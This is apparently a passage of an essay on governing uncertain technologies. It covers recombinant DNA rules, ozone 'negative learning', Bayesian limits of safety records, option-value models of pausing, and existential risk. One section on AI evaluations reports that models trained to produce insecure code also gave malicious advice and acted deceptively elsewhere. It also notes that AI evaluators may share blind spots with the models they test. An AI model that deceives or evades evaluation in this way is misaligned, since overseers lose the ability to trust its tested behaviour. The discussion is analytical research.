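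The premise therefore holds in this case, and the delay was modest. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that caution set the field back by two or three years at most. But Fredrickson writes in the preface that the early restrictions also hampered efforts to determine the actual risks.

### Studying something that changes

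The K-12 strain hardly changed, so what the Falmouth workshop concluded in 1977 still applied in 1981. Doctors had cultured the strain from a patient in the 1920s, and laboratories around the world were still using its descendants. By contrast, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* reports that the computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, by the time a two-year study is finished, the newest model has been trained with 16 to 25 times as much computing power as the one studied. Findings that are entirely correct for the older model may therefore be a poor guide to the newest.

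A simple model shows what this does to uncertainty. Let $V_t$ be the uncertainty about a technology's risk in year $t$, measured as a variance. Suppose that a year of study halves it, while a year of technical change adds 4 units:

$$V_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}V_t + 4$$

If uncertainty starts at 20, it falls to 14, then 11, then 9.5, and levels off at 8. If it starts at 2, because the technology is an offshoot of something familiar, it rises to 5, then 6.5, and also levels off at 8. More study lowers this level but cannot bring it to zero while the technology keeps changing. Monitoring is still worthwhile, since without it uncertainty would grow by 4 units every year, but a government that postpones a decision until no uncertainty remains will never make it.

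### Learning the wrong thing

New information can also move scientists' beliefs away from the truth, which climate researchers call "negative learning". Their standard example is the ozone layer. In 1976 a panel of the US National Research Council estimated that continued use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals would eventually destroy 7.5 per cent of stratospheric ozone. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) gives the estimate three years later as 16.5 per cent, although such figures were of doubtful significance according to a British government report. According to the online chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*, a report in March 1982 predicted a loss of 5 to 9 per cent, another in February 1984 predicted 2 to 4 per cent, and in October 1984 a British team under Joe Farman detected a 40 per cent loss over Antarctica in the southern spring.

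Between 1979 and 1984, the reports' estimates of eventual worldwide ozone loss fell, partly because emissions were lower, and the range narrowed. Readers had reason to think that the problem was shrinking and the science was becoming settled. The estimates are not fully comparable with Farman's result, because his team measured a seasonal loss in a single region. But the models had left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of particles in polar clouds, and these reactions caused the Antarctic loss. Scientists could have refined the reactions they did include for another decade without discovering the omission.

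*Learning about ozone depletion* (Crutzen and Oppenheimer, 2008) concludes that scientific learning can mislead policymakers, particularly where scientists combine limited observations with simplified models of a complex system. In Bayesian terms, this is because an analyst divides belief only among the models that somebody has thought of. If the true model is missing, more data will make the analyst more confident in whichever wrong model fits best.

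If reassuring reports all come from the same family of models, they share its omissions, and four may give a reviewer little more evidence than one. A measurement in a place where nobody has tested the models is more informative. Analysts can also reserve some probability for possibilities that none of their models include, although there is no formula for how much.

### What harmless years show

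A technology's good safety record is evidence that it is safe from common accidents, but it provides very little evidence about rare catastrophes. We can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how little the record should change our estimate of catastrophic risk.

Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that a technology cannot cause a catastrophe and that it causes one with probability $p$ in any given year. After $n$ years without a catastrophe, the probability that the technology is dangerous is

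$$P = \frac{(1-p)^n}{1+(1-p)^n}$$

It starts at 50 per cent. The table shows where it ends up.

| Yearly chance if dangerous | After 20 harmless years | After 100 harmless years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10.8% | 0.003% |
| 1 in 100 | 45.0% | 26.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49.5% | 47.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49.95% | 49.75% |

Twenty years without harm are strong evidence against a danger that strikes once a decade, but almost no evidence against one that strikes once in a thousand years. If the probability that the rarer danger exists starts at 50 per cent, it would take about 2,200 harmless years to bring it down to 10 per cent. Yet a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 adds up to nearly 10 per cent over a century.

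Counting experiments instead of years can reduce uncertainty a great deal. The National Academies quote an estimate of between 100,000 and a million recombinant DNA experiments worldwide without even "a sniffle". If there had been a million, all independent and equally risky, a chance of accident above about 3 in a million per experiment would very probably have led to at least one accident. The President's Commission likewise noted that wider exposure gives people more opportunity to detect rare events.

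This bound depends mostly on the assumption that all the experiments were equally risky. Most of them used K-12 or similar hosts, so the record is reassuring about those but provides almost no evidence about experiments with dangerous pathogens. The bound is also less reassuring if use grows, since at a rate of 3 in a million, another ten million experiments would cause about 30 accidents.

A delay between cause and harm weakens the evidence further. Richard Benedick, who negotiated the ozone treaty for the United States, told the Senate that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful depletion over the middle latitudes, even though CFC emissions had grown significantly. He added that the models predicted no global depletion for at least another twenty years at existing emissions (Benedick 2005). If harm follows its cause by decades, an analyst can learn even less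 from the years without observed harm than the table suggests.

### Sudden changes

Abrupt changes in complex systems can make a trigger fail, and they also limit what people can learn from past data. Someone who had never seen ice could record a pond's temperature every hour as it fell from 20°C to 1°C and still have no idea that the surface was about to become solid.

As AI developers use more data and computing power, a model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth, well-studied curve, but its specific abilities are much harder to predict. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, which OpenAI built in 2020 in much the same way as earlier models, only larger. It turned out to be able to learn a new task from a few demonstrations. A regulator who tracked average error would have had a poor indicator of the model's abilities, which mattered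 much more than the error itself.

Tests on a single system also miss faults that spread to others. A power cut can bring down the internet, which may cause further power cuts.

People also react to being monitored. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that when governments sort AI systems into risk categories, companies learn to design for the categories, so compliance can rise while harm moves to less supervised areas. Paz offers no data on how often this happens. If it is common, regulators should look for harm outside the regulated area before trusting an improving indicator.

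### What AI evaluations have settled

In an AI evaluation, testers give a model a set of tasks to find out what it can do or whether it misbehaves. These tests can settle a disagreement quickly. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, to be too hard for AI for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 then solved over 25 per cent of them, up from 2 per cent for previous models.

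Disagreement about severe risks has been more persistent. In 2025 *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* described the debate over AI's impact and regulation as increasingly polarised, often along the lines of academic disciplines or research communities. By then AI had already become too capable for several of the benchmarks researchers used to measure it. The paper's account of the debate is weak evidence because it is not a survey. A proper test would be to ask the same experts for the probability of particular disasters before and after a round of results, and see whether their estimates had converged.

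Better tests of AI ability might not reduce disagreement among experts. Some regard AI as an important kind of software product, and others as a transformation of society with unprecedented risks. Both groups can accept that a model scored 25 per cent on a mathematics test and still disagree about what follows, such as whether companies will connect capable systems to power grids without adequate safeguards. The test has no bearing on that question. Even two Bayesians need not agree more after seeing the same result if they interpret it differently.

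Studies of whether bad behaviour carries over from one setting to another are more relevant. Researchers found that AI systems that produced insecure computer code also tended to give malicious advice and act deceptively in apparently unrelated settings. The finding improved understanding, but it probably increased uncertainty for anyone who had assumed that such faults stay confined to one setting. It also means that a model's good behaviour in a narrow test is weaker evidence of its behaviour elsewhere than it appears.

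Developers increasingly use AI models to evaluate the safety of other AI models, which lets them run far more tests. But if the evaluator and the model it examines share a blind spot, many clean results could be as misleading as the shrinking ozone estimates.

Evaluations have reduced uncertainty about what particular models can do in tests, but no one has yet shown that they have narrowed disagreement about catastrophic risk.

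### When the premise holds

Monitoring is most likely to reduce uncertainty when successive studies examine much the same thing, and regulators have some influence over whether they do. NIH built its biological containment around K-12, which gave researchers a reason to keep working with one well-known organism, so each experiment added to what was known about it. If every laboratory had chosen its own bacterium, researchers would have learned much less about any of them from the same number of experiments.

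The possible harm also has to appear soon enough, and on a small enough scale, for someone to test it safely. NIH could expose mice to altered bacteria inside a secure laboratory. Scientists could not run a comparable experiment on the ozone layer, so they depended on models and on measurements of the atmosphere itself. In such cases it helps to fund observations that could show that the current model is wrong, and to give the work to people who have nothing to lose from an unwelcome result.

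When a harm is rare, understanding how it would come about is far more informative than a record of harmless years. Suppose again that a danger has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, and that scientists test its mechanism and get a result ten times as likely if the technology is safe as if it is dangerous. That result should shift an analyst's odds as much as about 2,300 harmless years would. The Falmouth workshop supplied this kind of evidence, because its experts considered what K-12 would need to cause disease and concluded that inserted DNA could not provide it.

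## When it pays to wait for information

Waiting for information deprives people of the technology in the meantime, even when the information is sure to come. Waiting is still worthwhile if the information could change the decision and if going ahead now would make that information useless. Economists worked out this reasoning in the 1970s while studying the development of wild land.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wilderness whose future value nobody yet knows. Its owner can preserve it now and build on it later, but cannot restore it after building. Preserving it is therefore worth more than the benefits of the wilderness itself, because the owner can still act on whatever people learn. Arrow and Fisher called this extra worth "quasi-option value".

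*Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. It shows that a planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if the planner is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average results. Henry's other paper that year, *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, uses the term "option value".

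### A worked example

Suppose people can use a technology for two periods. If it is safe, it yields a benefit of 10 in each period. With probability 0.05 it is dangerous, in which case it yields no benefit and causes a total harm of 300, whether people use it for one period or both. Allowing it now has an expected value of 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 300 = 4. Banning it permanently has a value of 0, so if these are the only two options, the government should allow it.

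The government could also pause for one period while scientists study the technology. If they are certain to find out whether it is safe, the government will allow it in the second period only if it is, so pausing is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. This is more than twice the value of allowing the technology now, even though the government gives up a period of benefits, because pausing removes the 5 per cent chance of losing 300.

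But the study might fail. Suppose it succeeds with probability $q$ and otherwise provides no information. With one period left, allowing the technology without that information would be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300 = −5.5, so after a failed study the government would refuse it and get 0. Pausing is therefore worth 9.5$q$, which is more than 4 when $q$ exceeds about 0.42. The option value of the pause is also 9.5$q$, because pausing would be worth nothing without the prospect of learning.

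More generally, let $p$ be the probability that the technology is dangerous, $b$ the benefit per period if it is safe, and $D$ the total harm if people use it and it is dangerous. Allowing it now is worth $2(1-p)b - pD$ and pausing is worth $q(1-p)b$, so pausing is better when

$$q > 2 - \frac{pD}{(1-p)b}$$

This formula applies when $pD$ is larger than $(1-p)b$, which with the figures above means a probability of danger above about 3.2 per cent. Below that, even a study that is certain to succeed is not worth a pause. Between that figure and 6.25 per cent, the choice between pausing and allowing the technology depends on how likely the study is to succeed. Above 6.25 per cent, allowing the technology is worse than banning it, and a pause with any chance of success is better than both.

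The result also depends on the harm being irreversible. Suppose instead that a dangerous technology does 150 in harm in each period of use, and that using it in the first period reveals the danger in time to stop before the second. Allowing it now is then worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 150 = 11.5, which is more than the value of waiting for even a perfect study.

### Trials, and harm that spreads

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information about the land would arrive over time, whether or not anyone built on it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call this "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. But people can learn about many technologies only by using them, and the obvious compromise between waiting and full deployment is a small trial.

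Suppose that a trial at one-tenth scale in the first period always reveals whether the technology is safe. If it is safe, it yields 1 during the trial and 10 afterwards. If it is dangerous and the harm shrinks with the scale of use, the trial causes a loss of 30. The trial's expected value is then 0.95 × 11 − 0.05 × 30 = 8.95. This is slightly less than the value of a pause with a perfect study, but more than the value of a pause if the study's chance of success is below about 94 per cent.

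If the harm spreads regardless of scale, the trial is worth 0.95 × 11 − 0.05 × 300 = −4.55. This is worse than a ban. It is also worse than allowing the technology outright, because the trial carries the same risk but provides only a tenth of the first period's benefit. The trial still reveals whether the technology is harmful, but too late to prevent the harm. Shrinking the trial to one-hundredth scale would lower its value further, to about −5.4.

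Many real technologies fall in between. Let $c$ be the probability that a dangerous technology escapes from the trial. It causes the full harm of 300 if it escapes and only 30 if it stays contained. The trial is then worth 8.95 − 13.5$c$, which is better than allowing the technology if $c$ is below about 0.37 and better than a ban if $c$ is below about 0.66.

In a drug trial with volunteers, $c$ is close to zero. It could be high for a microbe that reproduces in soil or a computer program that copies itself, and the people planning the trial may have no good estimate of it. For such technologies it makes sense to study containment first, by methods that don't require releasing anything. The weakened bacteria that NIH required for some recombinant DNA work are an example, since scientists could check in the laboratory how badly they survived. (If the possible loss has no clear upper limit,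 comparing averages in this way becomes doubtful in itself.)

### Two kinds of irreversibility

A pause is also partly irreversible, because nobody can recover the benefits lost in the first period. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that environmental policy involves two opposing irreversibilities. If a coal-burning power station has to install scrubbers and the pollution turns out to be mild, the owner cannot recover the cost, which is a reason to delay regulation. But the pollution may do permanent damage, which is a reason to regulate at once. Ordinary cost–benefit analysis compares acting now with never acting, so it leaves out both irreversibilities.

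In the worked example, waiting means that people stop using the technology while scientists study it, but in Pindyck's model it means that pollution continues while the government decides. So an industry that wants to postpone a rule and a campaigner who wants to postpone a technology can both appeal to option value. Which of them has the better case depends on how large each loss would be and how hard it would be to undo.

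Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, uses a hypothetical pollutant as an example. A policy that ends the emissions has an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion and prevents damage with an expected value of $2.5 billion, so standard cost-benefit analysis favours adopting it now. But in ten years the government will learn which of two equally likely values is correct for the yearly damage from each ton of pollution, $10 or $30. Waiting saves an expected $1.33 billion, because the government might never need the policy, and causes an expected $1.24 billion in extra damage, so waiting is slightly better.

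A small change in the assumptions can reverse the answer. If the pollutant decays at 1 per cent a year instead of 2, the damage from waiting rises to $1.49 billion and the government should act now. If the future damage per ton is either $0 or $40, with the same average as before, the damage from waiting falls to $0.82 billion and the case for waiting becomes much stronger. Under what Pindyck calls a "good news principle", only the mild outcome affects the value of waiting when the average stays the same, because that is when a government would regret having spent the money.

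The principle is easy to misapply to catastrophic risk, because discovering a new way for a technology to cause disaster normally raises the average harm as well as the spread of possible harms. If the severe outcome in Pindyck's example were $50 a ton instead of $30, and the average and current damage both rose to $30 a ton, the damage from waiting would be $1.66 billion and the government should act at once.

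Whether to act now or wait also depends on how much of a policy's cost a government can recover by repealing it. With Pindyck's original figures, acting now becomes the better choice if repeal would recover more than about three-quarters of the $2 billion. A rule whose cost is largely recoverable is therefore easier to justify on early evidence, which is a good reason to design rules that way. The same applies to a pause on a technology. If the pause in the worked example also had an unrecoverable cost of 3, for instance because trained staff left the field, the study would need a 74 per cent chance of success to justify the pause, instead of 42 per cent.

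Sims finds in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that the economic irreversibility is often larger than the environmental one. This finding concerns pollution, where damage usually builds up gradually, so it gives little guidance about a technology that could cause a sudden disaster.

### Whether the prospect of learning justifies caution

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) shows that people should not always hold back when scientists will soon know more about a danger. In its model, people consume a possibly toxic product in two periods, and scientists learn something about its toxicity in between. The damage comes in the second period and depends on how much of the product has accumulated. The question is whether the prospect of better science should make people consume less in the first period.

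Expecting better information later has two opposing effects on how much people will sacrifice today. People who expect to be well informed also expect to make better choices, so they are better off on average and have less reason to make sacrifices now. But better information also makes future consumption more variable, since people will consume a lot after good news and have to cut back sharply after bad news. That gives people who like to save against an uncertain future a reason to consume less now.

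Which effect is larger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Let $v(x)$ be the satisfaction people get from consuming $x$ in the second period. Economists measure risk aversion, the dislike of gambles, as $A = -v''/v'$, and prudence, the tendency to save against future risks, as $P = -v'''/v''$, where primes denote derivatives. Gollier and colleagues find that better information justifies more caution now only if $P > 2A$. This condition is also enough when the risk is small or has only two possible outcomes, but in general they need a further restriction on the form of $v$.

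For the commonly used function $v(x) = x^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ measures how strongly people dislike risk, $A$ is $\gamma/x$ and $P$ is $(\gamma+1)/x$, so the condition holds only if $\gamma$ is less than 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence doesn't establish that the condition holds.

They then add irreversibility by assuming that people cannot remove the toxic substance faster than it decays. This strengthens the case for caution when $P$ is at least $2A$. In their numerical example with $\gamma$ at 0.5, going from no information to the best information considered cuts ideal first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without irreversibility, and to less than 2 with it. With $\gamma$ at 2, better information raises consumption if people can reverse the accumulation. If they can't, the two effects conflict, and a further improvement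 in information may raise or lower consumption.

The worked example avoids these complications because its government is risk-neutral and faces an all-or-nothing choice, much like those that Arrow, Fisher and Henry studied. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that their result holds more widely than economists generally recognise, though it fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. Ongoing research is therefore by itself a weak argument for a restriction, but a much better one when the harm is irreversible and the decision cannot be taken in small steps.

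### How fast to adopt a technology

A government usually has more choices than a pause and full permission. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI, sector by sector, when it might lead to a disaster. After a disaster, some of the sectors that use the technology cannot go back to the old one. A sector should adopt it when

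$$G > \mu \lambda \eta L$$

Here $G$ is the extra output the sector would gain now, $\mu$ is the current probability that the technology will ever cause a disaster, and $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive in that case. $\eta$ is the probability that the sector could not switch back, and $L$ is what it would lose by being stuck. Each year without a disaster lowers $\mu$, so more sectors adopt the technology, slowly at first and then faster.

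In their illustration, $\mu$ starts at 20 per cent, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, half the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology raises annual growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 per cent. They assume that the damage grows with the technology's capability, and high future growth makes a few years' delay matter less, so a better technology should be adopted more slowly. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, a faster-growing technology should instead spread faster.

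The timescales are only illustrative. Acemoglu and Lensman start the new technology at the same quality as the old one, so the first adopters gain almost nothing, and this slows adoption whatever the risk. The more robust conclusion is that firms will adopt too fast if they bear only part of the damage. One remedy they propose is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough, while allowing it in the others.

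They also assume that people learn at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) shows that this assumption strongly affects the results. It compares learning in a laboratory with learning from real use, and reversible with irreversible adoption. The table shows how each case changes early adoption, compared with a world in which nobody can learn. An optimist is someone who would adopt the technology given their present beliefs.

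| How people learn | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| From real use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, sometimes faster for a pessimist |
| In a laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Learning from use can greatly raise the probability of harm at which adoption is still justified. Suppose the harm per period is ten times the benefit, adoption is reversible, and one period of full use reveals whether the technology is harmful. Without learning, a government should adopt the technology only if the probability of harm is below 10 per cent. If the government can learn and does not discount the future, adoption is justified up to about 18 per cent in Gans's model. Gans thinks laboratory study works well for drugs and building materials but less well where harm depends on how people respond, as with generative AI in schools.

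*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology that it cannot scale back. It knows at least as much about the dangers as the regulator but cares less about harm to others. The regulator gets the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm knows, by capping how far the firm may scale up in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. A firm that stays below the cap has probably learned something worrying, so the regulator should let it go slowly without penalty. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), shows why a tax alone is not enough. Without a hard limit, a firm might keep finding just enough good news to continue when society would prefer to stop, and the losses have no upper bound.

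Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because later systems did no significant harm and taught people a lot. The record of those systems is fair evidence about common harms but weak evidence about rare catastrophes.

In all these models, the economist chooses how fast time or use produces knowledge. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes that rate the main unknown. Gan's regulator promises to keep the monthly chance of losing control of AI below about 1 per cent, and to delay no advance by more than 12 months because a rival could catch up. Gan takes these figures from the AI Futures Project, a research group that arrived at them by judgement rather than measurement.

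Without protection, the most capable system in this scenario would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. That would take 17.2 of the 30 months before the deadline, even if a laboratory used all its computing power for it. The regulator can keep its promises on both the ceiling and the deadline only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, and the true minimum may be somewhat higher. At the lowest productivity for which Gan can show a workable plan, doing safety research first leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent if development proceeds at full speed.

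Gan also separates the danger of building a stronger system from that of running existing ones. A pause in development removes only the first danger. The worked example is based on the assumption that a pause carries no risk, which is reasonable for a technology that nobody uses yet but understates the risk from one already in wide use.

### When nobody agrees on the probabilities

These calculations require probabilities, but under deep uncertainty experts do not agree on any. The worked example shows how much this disagreement matters for each choice. The table varies the probability that the technology is dangerous and assumes the study is certain to succeed.

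| Probability of danger | Allow now | Pause and study | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.8 | 9.9 | 0 |
| 5% | 4 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 10% | −12 | 9 | 0 |

The value of a pause varies far less across the three probabilities than the value of allowing the technology, so experts who disagree about the danger by a factor of ten could still agree that a pause is worth about 9 or 10. Pausing has a maximum regret of 6.9 across them, compared with 21 for allowing the technology and 16.8 for a ban. If the government chooses by maximum regret, a less reliable study can also justify a pause. Pausing has the smallest maximum regret as long as $q$ is above about 0.25, even if the government refuses the technology whenever the study fails.

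This robustness depends on the range of opinion the government takes seriously. If every credible estimate were below 3 per cent, allowing the technology would be best under all of them. Disagreement about the size of the harm has much the same effect as disagreement about its probability, since a government that is sure to learn the truth never suffers the harm.

Uncertainty about $q$ weakens the case for a pause far more. The pause is worth anything from 0, if the study is certain to fail, to 9.5, if it is certain to succeed, and there is often no record for estimating the chance of success. Uncertainty about whether harm spreads is just as serious for a trial, which is worth 8.95 if harm stays contained and −4.55 if it spreads. The cap that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend is robust to what the firm knows and wants, but the regulator must still set it using its own probabilities.

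Some people also dislike unknown odds more than known ones, which is called ambiguity aversion. Gollier and Treich's *Precautionary principle* lists it as a possible reason for precaution, alongside irreversibility and prudence. But it does not automatically support a pause, because the chance that a study will succeed may be as unknown as the danger.

Governments can at least influence $q$. Before ordering a pause, they can name the experiment that would settle the question, fund it and give scientists access to the technology. If nobody does research during a one-period pause, $q$ is zero, and in the worked example the pause is worth 4 less than allowing the technology straight away.

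## Learning about risks when one failure could be final

A pause gives scientists time to study a danger, but some dangers may become clear only when they cause damage. Regulators can revise their rules after a crop fails or a car crashes, but they could not do so after human extinction.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), concluded that people cannot manage such risks by trial and error, because they would have "no opportunity to learn from errors". Applied to adaptive governance, the objection goes like this:

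1. Adaptive governance depends on learning from errors.
2. An existential catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it.
3. Therefore nobody can rely on adaptive governance to prevent one.

People might survive an existential catastrophe and understand exactly what had gone wrong, but they could not undo the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, so the objection to relying on learning from failure still holds. The objection is weaker for slow disasters. One of Bostrom's categories is a civilisation that drifts, gradually but irrevocably, until the things people value have almost disappeared. This drift could produce years of evidence while people could still reverse it.

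An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies argues that technology could not cause an unrecoverable disaster, because people are not powerful enough to build a weapon that would kill everyone and can recover from the mistakes that science normally makes. Past recoveries are weak evidence for this, because nobody would be left to record a failure to recover.

Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, show what can be inferred about a risk from how long people have survived it. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If nature had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping them out each century, they would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting this long, so the natural risk is probably lower than 1 in 500 per century. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years. Even if they had a 50 per cent chance per century of destroying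 civilisation, it would have had a 57 per cent chance of surviving those 80 years.

Adaptive governance doesn't depend only on learning from errors, because regulators can also revise a rule after an experiment or a better theory. The NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA without ever seeing an epidemic caused by a recombinant organism. Errors are necessary only for trial and error in the strict sense, where people try something and see whether it goes wrong. The objection that adaptive governance depends on errors is therefore right only in that people cannot learn to prevent an existential catastrophe by suffering one.

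This explains how Beckstead and Ord can reject trial and error and still call for "adaptive institutions", which can learn from other sources. They want governments to investigate possible existential risks and prepare responses even while the threat is speculative. Such early responses will often be wrong, which makes it more important to be able to revise them. Acting before any disaster is politically difficult because an institution has to impose visible costs on particular industries for a benefit that is spread over everybody and largely invisible. Beckstead and Ord call this a classic recipe for regulatory failure.

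### The dangers of trial without error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that trying to avoid all errors was itself dangerous. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky argued that if nobody may try anything without a guarantee against error, nobody can do anything new. Wildavsky thought the steam engine would never have met that requirement. First models are rarely reliable, and they become safer because people use them, find the faults and fix them, so fewer trials leave more faults undiscovered.

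Wildavsky also argued that precaution can make catastrophe more likely. Guarding against every conceivable harm is expensive, so it drives out small producers and leaves a few large organisations that all work the same way. When something unexpected happens, they fail together, and the money that could have paid for recovery has already been spent on prevention. The letter supports this with reasoning but no data, and the effect must depend on the rule, since a government can also require variety. Wildavsky himself would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy supply.

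Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, an American think tank, applies the argument to AI. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) warns that forbidding experiments in advance creates its own risks, because people lose the growth and welfare the experiments would have brought. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), Thierer adds that sweeping controls could create new existential risks by blocking technologies that would reduce existing ones. As evidence, he cites nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation, where he says regulation badly disrupted learning from experience.

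This evidence comes from fields where society could survive the accidents. Beckstead and Ord accept most of what it implies. They point out that British life expectancy has doubled to 80 in about 150 years, and that this figure already reflects the deaths caused by new technologies. But it cannot reflect a disaster that has not happened yet. The usual reply to Wildavsky and Thierer is therefore that trial and error is right for most risks but not for catastrophic ones.

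Wildavsky largely agreed. The 1979 letter recommends guarding against the "most likely or most dangerous" evils and relying on recovery for the rest. According to the publisher's summary of Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988), society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), Wildavsky and Weiner imagine a society so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause catastrophe, and conclude that its members would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from.

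So the two sides disagree mainly about how many risks belong in the exception, and whether anyone can identify them in time. In *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky doubt that anyone can, because preventing a harm requires knowing what it is, how probable it is and how to stop it without making things worse, and this is often impossible. The objection partly applies to Bostrom, whose list of ways the world could end includes "something unforeseen", which no specific prohibition can cover. But if people cannot tell which trials would be fatal, they also cannot promise that the next one will be survivable.

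Thierer generally favours soft law but concedes that it is inadequate for some existential threats, where governments will still need hard law. Yet the 2023 study suggests that soft law may be all that is available even where precaution might be justified, because rival countries won't agree to give up a capability. The two statements are consistent, and together they imply that some of the worst threats may have no adequate remedy.

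### Learning without the disaster

**Near misses.** In a near miss, events lead towards a disaster but stop short. Beckstead and Ord quote President Kennedy's later estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis had been "somewhere between one out of three and even". This is only one participant's impression, but the crisis showed how two governments could come close to a war that neither wanted.

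People can learn from a near miss how a disaster could happen and which safeguards failed, but they learn much less about how reliable the safeguard that held is. Suppose a system has one near miss a year, and each time only the last safeguard prevents a disaster. After 20 years without a disaster, an analyst can say with 95 per cent confidence only that this safeguard fails less than about 14 per cent of the time. The yearly risk of disaster could therefore be up to 14 per cent, the same limit the analyst would get from the 20 disaster-free years without knowing about the near misses. If engineers can test the safeguard separately 1,000 times without a failure, the upper limit on the yearly risk falls to 0.3 per cent. Near misses are therefore most useful when people can test whatever prevented the disaster. In the missile crisis, this was largely the judgement of a few frightened people,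 which nobody can test repeatedly in the same way.

**Small-scale harms** are informative when the large harm would work in the same way. A local epidemic shows how a disease spreads and how quickly hospitals respond. But natural epidemics may be a poor guide to the worst case. Beckstead and Ord explain that natural selection limits how destructive a pathogen can be, because one that spread too easily and killed too many of its hosts would run out of them. Bioengineers might overcome that limit, so even centuries of medical records don't show how bad an engineered pandemic could be.

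Experience of smaller disasters can also mislead the people who have to respond. Bostrom thinks wars, epidemics and industrial accidents shaped our attitudes to risk, and that we may not fear an existential disaster enough because nobody has seen one.

In 2001 Australian researchers modified mousepox, a virus that normally does not kill mice, and accidentally raised its fatality rate to 60 per cent, even among mice immune to the original virus. By 2003 another team had raised the rate to 100 per cent and found treatments that protected the mice. Without these laboratory experiments, people might have discovered the danger in an attack. The experiments could not show how a similar change would affect smallpox in humans, although Bostrom reports a suspicion that it would make the disease deadlier.

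Scientists disagree about how much they can learn from such tests. Some researchers modified H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. According to Beckstead and Ord, supporters say the work helps with vaccines and with surveillance for dangerous strains. Opponents reply that it does little for vaccines, and that laboratories take too long to collect and sequence natural samples for the work to help with surveillance. They also point out that a mutation's effect depends on the virus's other genes, so a result from one strain may not apply to another.

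A test can also be dangerous in itself. If the organism might escape, a trial can be worse than a ban, as the worked example of an uncontainable trial showed. Even when an experiment is perfectly contained, the knowledge it produces may spread. The mousepox researchers quickly published their results in the open literature, where an attacker could read them as easily as a doctor could.

Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists could safely check this only with theoretical models, because the direct experiment was to detonate a bomb. They now know that ignition was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because decision-makers have to act on what they know at the time.

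Particle accelerators raise a similar problem. According to the best current theories, a collision in an accelerator cannot destroy the planet, but physicists build accelerators because those theories may be incomplete. Bostrom finds it more reassuring that cosmic rays have long produced collisions at much higher energy densities without harm. Some doubt remains because an accelerator might combine other conditions in a way that nature does not.

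When no comparable natural event has tested a theory of risk, an error in the theory may be a bigger danger than the one it describes. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is wrong, in which case the chance of disaster is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the calculated figure. Making the calculation more precise would hardly change this, but independently checking its assumptions could change it a great deal. Wildavsky and Wildavsky give an example from cancer research, where models that all fitted the data gave risk estimates for a chemical that differed by factors of thousands. Scientists could choose among the models only if they understood how the chemical caused cancer.

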